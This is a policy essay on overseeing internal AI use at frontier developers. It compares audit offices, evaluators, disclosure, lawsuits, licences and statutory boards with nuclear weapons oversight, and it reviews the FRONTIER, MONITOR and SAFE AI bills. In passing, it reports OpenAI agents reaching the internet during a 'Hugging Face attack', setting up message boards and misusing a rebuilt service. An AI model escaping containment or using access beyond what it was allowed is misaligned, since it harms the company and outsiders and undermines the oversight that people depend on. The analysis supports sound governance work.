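After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller ones. OpenAI says the pause caused significant cost and delay. It also introduced a rule that, for the most severe alerts about its agents, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

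In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. According to Amodei, no incident prompted the delay. Smaller research projects would continue. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Such forecasts are rough, but delaying one large training run doesn't delay all of a company's other work.

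Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model internally for capabilities research, meaning work to make AI more capable. The wait resembles a hold point at Aldermaston, except that there the operator can't proceed until the regulator agrees. Anthropic set the length of its own wait and doesn't need outside approval to proceed when it ends.

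These decisions cost money, so they were more than symbolic. They also show that stopping or delaying internal work is technically possible, which matters for any law that would require it. But both companies chose when to do so and for how long, and either can change its mind if a competitor pulls ahead.

### The National Security Agency's reported request

The New York Times reported that in early December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and spies on foreign ones, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The agency reportedly wanted any further work left to a small team that would coordinate with it.

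In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had reported them to the government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks.

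The statement announced no pause and did not mention a request for one. It cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things. The companies said that looking for weaknesses before releasing a model gives defenders time to act, and there is a good case for this. Both plan to move their own systems to newer encryption by mid-2027, several years sooner than they had intended. They say the newer encryption doesn't share the weaknesses.

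The government's public warnings were confusing. On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice that day the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

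A private request lets officials with security clearances act within days and discuss a flaw that they could not safely describe in a public hearing. But the government learned of these discoveries because the companies told it, and the companies are free to refuse a request. The companies say they consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. Nobody has published the request, so outsiders can't tell whether the restrictions announced on 5 December were what the NSA asked for or what the companies offered instead.

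## Which forms of oversight could work for internal AI use

At least six forms of oversight, each already tried on other hazardous work, could apply to internal AI use. The table compares them on the five requirements that GAO set in 1987 for an overseer of the weapons complex. It describes how each form usually works, though most real schemes would combine several.

| Form | Independence | Expertise | Access | Duty to answer | Published findings |
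|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety or audit office | No | Yes | The best of the six | Only to the company's own directors | Rarely |
| Invited evaluator | Partly | Yes, but few people | On the company's terms | None | What the company allows |
| Mandatory disclosure | No, the company writes it | Yes | None for the reader | Usually none | Partly |
| General law enforced by courts | Yes | Borrowed from witnesses | Once a case begins | Yes | Mostly |
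| Statutory board | Yes | It must hire | Yes | Yes | Yes, except secrets |
| Licence or registration | Yes, if the regulator is separate | It must hire | Yes | Yes | Varies |

The table shows what each form of oversight could achieve under conditions that may not hold for AI companies. The Safety Board would have scored well even in November 2026, when it had one member and couldn't get a schedule from Nevada.

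### An audit office that reports to the directors

Internal oversight seems to work when the people who receive bad news would suffer from ignoring it. The naval reactors programme policed itself well, partly because the navy needed reactors that worked. But internal safety staff have often been right and still been ignored, as Crawford's committee was at the Energy Department in 1981.

That is partly true of AI developers. Their managers would suffer if agents wrecked the company's computers, but much less if the harm fell on people outside the company. A delay, however, costs them money immediately. OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests a more ordinary use for an audit office, which is to notice when one team's warning never reaches the people handling security.

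*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes an office that reports to the company's directors. It could audit the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or the way the company makes decisions. Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger but go out of date fastest, and they may be impossible for unreleased models that change quickly. Audits of decision-making cost less and stay current for longer. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists and controls how much sensitive material each of them sees.

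Stix and colleagues propose that each company add a technical team to monitor internal use and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board to supervise decisions about it.

A company's managers can cut the budget of an internal audit office they dislike, and no internal design can prevent that. But outside overseers need good internal records. Anthropic found its fourth security incident only because staff were gathering material for METR. A law could therefore require an internal audit office whose reports go, unedited, to someone outside the company.

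### Evaluators whom the company chooses

Invited experts did some of their best work on the weapons plants after Chernobyl, when the energy secretary wanted a credible assessment and the reviewers knew how better-run reactors worked. AI companies also had reasons to want credibility in 2026. But METR's staff have no well-run developer from a more mature industry to compare a frontier developer with, and a company can stop inviting them.

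*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A company under such a deadline must have an auditor, but it may still be able to choose a lenient one. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects auditors without licences or standards to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" (quoted in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim, 2026).

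The main federal AI bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), tries to prevent this. Its July text would require private verifiers to hold a licence and show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled. It could keep the licence if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a good reason to report weaknesses, though they might protect themselves by listing every trivial fault. The July text would still let developers hire their own verifiers. Having an agency assign verifiers to companies would address the problem more directly.

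Evaluators also need the trust of politicians. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) notes that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI. A body that Congress set up and staffed would face the same suspicion if it hired the same people, but it would have to defend its appointments in public.

### Disclosure, and someone to check it

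Publicity changed the weapons complex when it reached people who could act on it, such as Senator Glenn. Self-reporting worked less well, and the Energy Department's enforcement staff had to look into hundreds of issues that nobody had entered in the reporting system. Internal AI use is harder for outsiders to check than a leaking plant, because there are no customers or neighbours with contaminated wells to notice problems.

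Current state laws also specify little about what a company should reveal. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* offers a template covering capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, and discusses the risks of disclosing each. The template is meant for both public documents and the confidential reports that California and New York require. Stix and colleagues suggest that developers write a "system card" describing the system's abilities, tests and safeguards before internal use begins, and share it with selected government agencies. They suggest that the government might help with energy and security in return.

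Companies object that disclosure helps rivals and thieves, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for removing evidence from METR's November assessment. Companies can address this by giving officials a fuller report than they publish. The two versions may leave different impressions, as happened with Anthropic's August report, so an independent reviewer should read both.

### What lawsuits can reach

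Pollution law reached the weapons plants first because it already covered them and because prosecutors did not have to meet production targets. AI companies are also covered by existing law, and the prosecutors who enforce it have no production targets either. The companies never had the Energy Department's claim to immunity, and California is already suing OpenAI. According to Hashim and colleagues, the proposed SAFE AI Act would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

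Lawsuits work best when a victim notices the harm. If an AI system quietly corrupts a company's safety research, nobody outside the company has an injury to sue over yet. A court ruling can also take years to change anything, as happened with the weapons plants that lacked waste permits.

Supporters of liability can reply that companies take care to prevent accidents if they expect to pay for them. This argument is good when applied to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. It is weaker for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and its managers have little financial reason to worry about damages beyond that amount.

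### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A board or a licence would need considerable changes to suit AI companies. The Safety Board writes to the energy secretary, who runs the department and must ask Congress for money every year. A private AI developer has no such official in charge, so a board would write to a chief executive whose budget no committee controls. Congress could require the company to respond and fine it if it didn't. Fines might work better on a company than on a department, which pays with taxpayers' money.

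Someone would still have to decide what happens after a company refuses. The federal bills would give the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models. The department has no AI production quota, but it promotes American business, and combining promotion with safety worked badly at the Atomic Energy Commission.

With internal AI use, the secrets are mostly trade secrets, so the company decides what is secret rather than the government. At a weapons site, the government could give an inspector a clearance, but a company has an interest in calling embarrassing material confidential. Congress could deal with most of this as it did for the Safety Board, by giving the overseer access to the material and forbidding it to publish the protected parts.

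Theft of a model's weights is a more serious concern, since each additional person with access gives spies another way to obtain them. Gomez and colleagues describe tiers of access, secure rooms for sensitive material, and time and rate limits on auditors' use. An inspector could also read incident records and monitoring alerts without access to the weights. In Britain's arrangement for secret warhead data, a second regulator confirms that a justification exists. This arrangement would not transfer well to AI unless another public body could provide that confirmation.

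AI also lacks agreed safety standards, whereas the Safety Board could compare a weapons reactor with the rules for civilian ones. The test in the July text of FRONTIER is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent experts could reach opposite answers. But the Atomic Energy Commission also had few written standards until licensing forced it to justify its decisions. An AI overseer could start with narrow questions, such as whether agents in a hacking test can reach the internet, and publish its reasons for each answer.

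Most of the experts work at the companies, which can pay far more than a government. But there are few companies to watch, which makes oversight easier to staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. An overseer with a staff of 110, the Safety Board's current size, could assign 22 people to each, about nine times as many as METR had at Anthropic in the autumn.

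Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after its fourth incident. One person reading a transcript a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 4,000 years to read that many, so even 22 people couldn't do it. Inspectors would have to use AI for most of the reading, as METR did at OpenAI, but preferably a model from another company.

Finally, software has no physical boundary like the fence around a weapons site. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that call on other AI systems and modify the code those systems depend on, which makes it hard to say where one system ends. A company can also move a model to a rented data centre in another country. The law could treat the whole company as the site, including every computer it owns or rents, which is close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate the developer rather than each model. This approach would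 not help once someone had stolen the model's weights.

### Advice for a company in a race

For 20 years, energy secretaries accepted every formal recommendation from the Safety Board. They had to respond publicly and answer to the committees that controlled their budget, and the board's engineers had seen the plants firsthand. An AI board could also have engineers who see the work firsthand, and companies could be required to respond publicly to its recommendations. But no committee would control the companies' budgets, so the board would need to be backed by fines or by an official with the power to stop work.

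An advisory board can't enforce its recommendations, and this is a bigger weakness for AI than it was for plutonium. A company that thinks it is weeks ahead of a rival may prefer an embarrassing letter to a delay. But many useful recommendations would be easy to follow, such as separating test agents from the internet or telling the security team what another team has seen. If the company refused a more burdensome recommendation twice, the board could refer it to the official with the power to stop the work. The board could also start before anyone had agreed on a full set of standards, which would be much harder for a licensing regulator.

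### A licence that begins with use

Aldermaston's licence lets a regulator that isn't responsible for delivering warheads examine the work before it starts. Britain requires the licence because a company, rather than the ministry, runs the site. By that reasoning, a private AI developer has no claim to an exemption. Oversight of AI could apply to possession, as the rules for anthrax do, so that it would cover a model even if the company never sold it.

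But the possession rule failed when laboratories didn't know what they had. AI developers may similarly discover what a model can do only after training it. Basing the trigger on facts known in advance would be safer, such as the computing power for a training run or the permissions that staff plan to give a system. A computing threshold needs to be lowered regularly as training becomes more efficient, but the July text of FRONTIER allows officials to raise its threshold of 10²⁶ operations and not to lower it.

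AI researchers would reasonably object that they change models all the time and can't wait for a permit each time. They wouldn't have to. Aldermaston's staff work mostly under their own procedures and stop for the regulator only at agreed hold points. An AI licence could have three:

- the first internal use of a new frontier model;
- permission for a model to change training code or the company's monitoring;
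- any test in which agents try to break into computers.

Registration would be enough for the rest. The operator would list its frontier models and their main uses, and inspectors would check the list. This would cost far less than a full licence, and it would show what companies are running, which New York's register of companies does not.

The regulator would also need enough staff to test models on time. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed framework in which a government evaluator must test a model before release but can't block it, and in which the developer may release the model if the evaluator misses a deadline. Under that rule, an understaffed evaluator could miss deadlines, and developers could then release models before testing was finished. If developers instead had to wait however long testing took, an understaffed evaluator could halt the industry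 by accident. A short waiting period that could be extended once would limit both problems.

### Five hundred days

The Safety Board's timetable is too slow for AI. The secretary has 45 days to answer a recommendation, 90 days to produce a plan and a year to carry it out, 500 days in all. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need.

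A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, so 500 days allows about 4.6 doublings, or a 24-fold increase. If the trend continues, the same calculation gives rough estimates for other intervals.

| Interval | Days | Doublings | Increase in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model for capabilities research | 14 | 0.1 | 9 per cent |
| Quarterly summaries to California and New York | 91 | 0.8 | 1.8-fold |
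| FRONTIER's six-monthly assessments | 183 | 1.7 | 3.2-fold |
| FRONTIER's annual audits | 365 | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| Safety Board timetable | 500 | 4.6 | 24-fold |
| Delay before most of the SAFE AI Act takes effect | 548 | 5.0 | 32-fold |

The table is best read as a guide to how out of date a finding about a model's abilities might be by the time someone acts on it. A finding about who approves access to the weights would go out of date much more slowly. The figures don't measure danger, which also depends on what the model tries to do, which systems it can reach, and whether anyone is watching. METR's tasks are mostly software, and a model that can work 24 times longer isn't 24 times more likely to hurt anyone. Some gains in ability may not affect safety, while a small improvement in hacking could affect it a great deal.

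The Hugging Face incident gives a more concrete reason for shorter deadlines. By 26 May, an agent had reached the internet. If a board had written to OpenAI that day, a 45-day deadline would have expired on 10 July, when the agents already had a second message board.

A company could reasonably have 7 days to answer, another 14 to produce a plan and 60 more to finish the work. The total of 81 days is about three-quarters of a doubling time. It is also shorter than the roughly 110 days between major model releases that Gomez and colleagues cite, so the company would usually finish the fix before the next release. For a serious and immediate threat, the company should have to report within 24 hours what it has done.

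Some repairs would take longer, particularly retraining a model or rebuilding a data centre's security. Meanwhile, the company could keep using the model with fewer permissions, much as the K-reactor restarted at reduced power. Someone should also check the repair, since OpenAI's agents soon misused the service that staff had rebuilt.

### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER bill has been before the House since 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, one of its original sponsors, has since revised it. Hashim and colleagues compare the revised version with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Anthropic's draft, made public in October, would do less.

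| Proposal | Who examines the company | How it covers internal use | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Licensed private verifiers | Safety frameworks and risk reports include it | Commerce Department |
| MONITOR | Private verification organisations | Its licence applies to release | Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the company | Tests come before internal use | Commerce Department |
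| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators who certify themselves | A court order could cover a model's use | A federal court, if Commerce asks |

FRONTIER borrows heavily from California's law, including its narrow definition of "deploy", but goes further in other respects. Its July text counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident even if nobody is hurt. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that large developers would have to report catastrophic risk from internal use and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. A company that ignored one duty for 100 days could therefore owe $100 million, compared with New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation.

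The most demanding duties apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The bill tracker PolicyRisk lists verifier assessments at least every six months, access to unredacted material, and strict timelines after each assessment. Hashim and colleagues note that the revised bill has no binding federal safety standards, so much would depend on what each verifier considered acceptable.

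Anthropic's draft would set a high bar for stopping a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then need a court order. Hashim notes that the judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. The draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from not stopping the model.

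There is a case for involving a judge, because an official with unlimited discretion could punish a company for political reasons. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft with that fear in mind. A judge who could suspend a model for a few days while hearing the evidence would protect the company without leaving a dangerous system running. Hashim also thinks the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than FRONTIER's. The draft's larger weakness is that the Commerce Department could never set standards for models or evaluators, even as both changed. Anthropic has said it will revise the wording that overrides state laws.

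The SAFE AI Act would do the most about internal use. Its regulator could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or require a certain amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. One of its sponsors says, "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would allow emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would wait 18 months. Some delay is unavoidable because the agency must hire people and write rules, but it could require registration and incident reports in the first few weeks, since neither needs elaborate standards.

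None of these bills is close to becoming law, and any that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to start again. Massachusetts may act sooner. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the state Senate has passed a requirement for independent tests of the most capable models. The state House's version lacks this requirement, and the two chambers have until 5 January to agree.

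### Inspectors who stay on site

The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be the closest thing in these bills to the resident inspectors that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission placed at power plants after Three Mile Island. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes a similar proposal, the Assure Act, which would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

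A resident inspector sees ordinary work, including events that nobody has written a report about yet. METR's investigators reached OpenAI only after the Hugging Face attack. An inspector stationed there in May could have followed the agents' first messages as staff discovered them, and asked in July whether the security team knew. The inspector might not have made the connection, since OpenAI's own staff didn't.

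An inspector at a software company would need an account on its systems more than a desk in the building. Kwon and Casper note that nuclear inspectors have real-time access to monitoring data. An AI inspector would need the equivalent: a current list of models and their permissions, alerts from the monitoring system, incident discussions, and the right to question staff in private. Read-only access would be enough for most of this and would reduce the risk of someone using an inspector's account to alter the systems.

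Inspectors who work beside a company's staff every day may start to share its views. A regulator can rotate inspectors between companies and limit their freedom to take jobs there, though strict limits would make inspectors harder to hire. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, with so few frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than assessments by a new private industry. However, an unsympathetic administration can withdraw government inspectors more easily than private ones.

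None of the four federal proposals would create a body like the Safety Board, which is separate from the regulator and can demand a public answer but cannot give orders. FRONTIER's timelines after each assessment are the closest equivalent, but a private firm hired by the developer does the assessments. A board could work alongside resident inspectors, who would report facts to it, and the board would decide which facts required an answer.

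### Writing a law for empty seats and closed files

A law for an AI board should assume that a future president won't fill its seats and that companies will interpret its powers as narrowly as they can. Both have happened to the Safety Board, with the Energy Department in the companies' place. The following provisions would make the same failures less likely:

- Members stay in office until their successors arrive, as Safety Board members could before 2019.
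- A majority of the members actually serving can issue a recommendation. If only one remains, the board's senior engineer must also sign, so that one person doesn't hold the whole power.
- Inspectors have a right of access in their own names, which continues even if the board has no members.
- A company has five working days to supply what an inspector requests. A refusal must be in writing, with a legal reason and an executive's signature, and silence counts as a refusal.
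- The company must hand over disputed material while a judge decides whether the board may keep it. Otherwise a company could win most disputes by waiting.
- Developers pay for the board through a fixed levy, as they will for New York's office. They have no say in how the board spends it, and the board doesn't depend on a yearly appropriation.
- The board publishes its inspectors' regular reports and marks every deletion. A company can ask for deletions, but the board decides.
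- If a company twice refuses a recommendation that the board considers urgent, the Commerce Secretary has seven days to decide. If the secretary does nothing, the activity in question stops for up to 30 days.

The last provision revives the automatic closure in Glenn's bill. Companies would oppose it more than any other provision, because an official could stop their work by failing to act. The 30-day limit and a right to go to court would reduce that risk. Limiting the pause to one activity would also help, since a company could stop an unsafe test without switching off every model it uses.

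Other enforcers can help when the federal government loses interest, since no statutory wording can make a president nominate board members or the U.S. attorney general collect fines. States and private citizens enforced the waste laws at nuclear weapons plants while the Energy Department was still arguing that some of those laws didn't apply. Similarly, under FRONTIER, state attorneys general could ask to receive companies' reports and then seek the same daily fines as the federal government. An AI board could also send them its unanswered recommendations.
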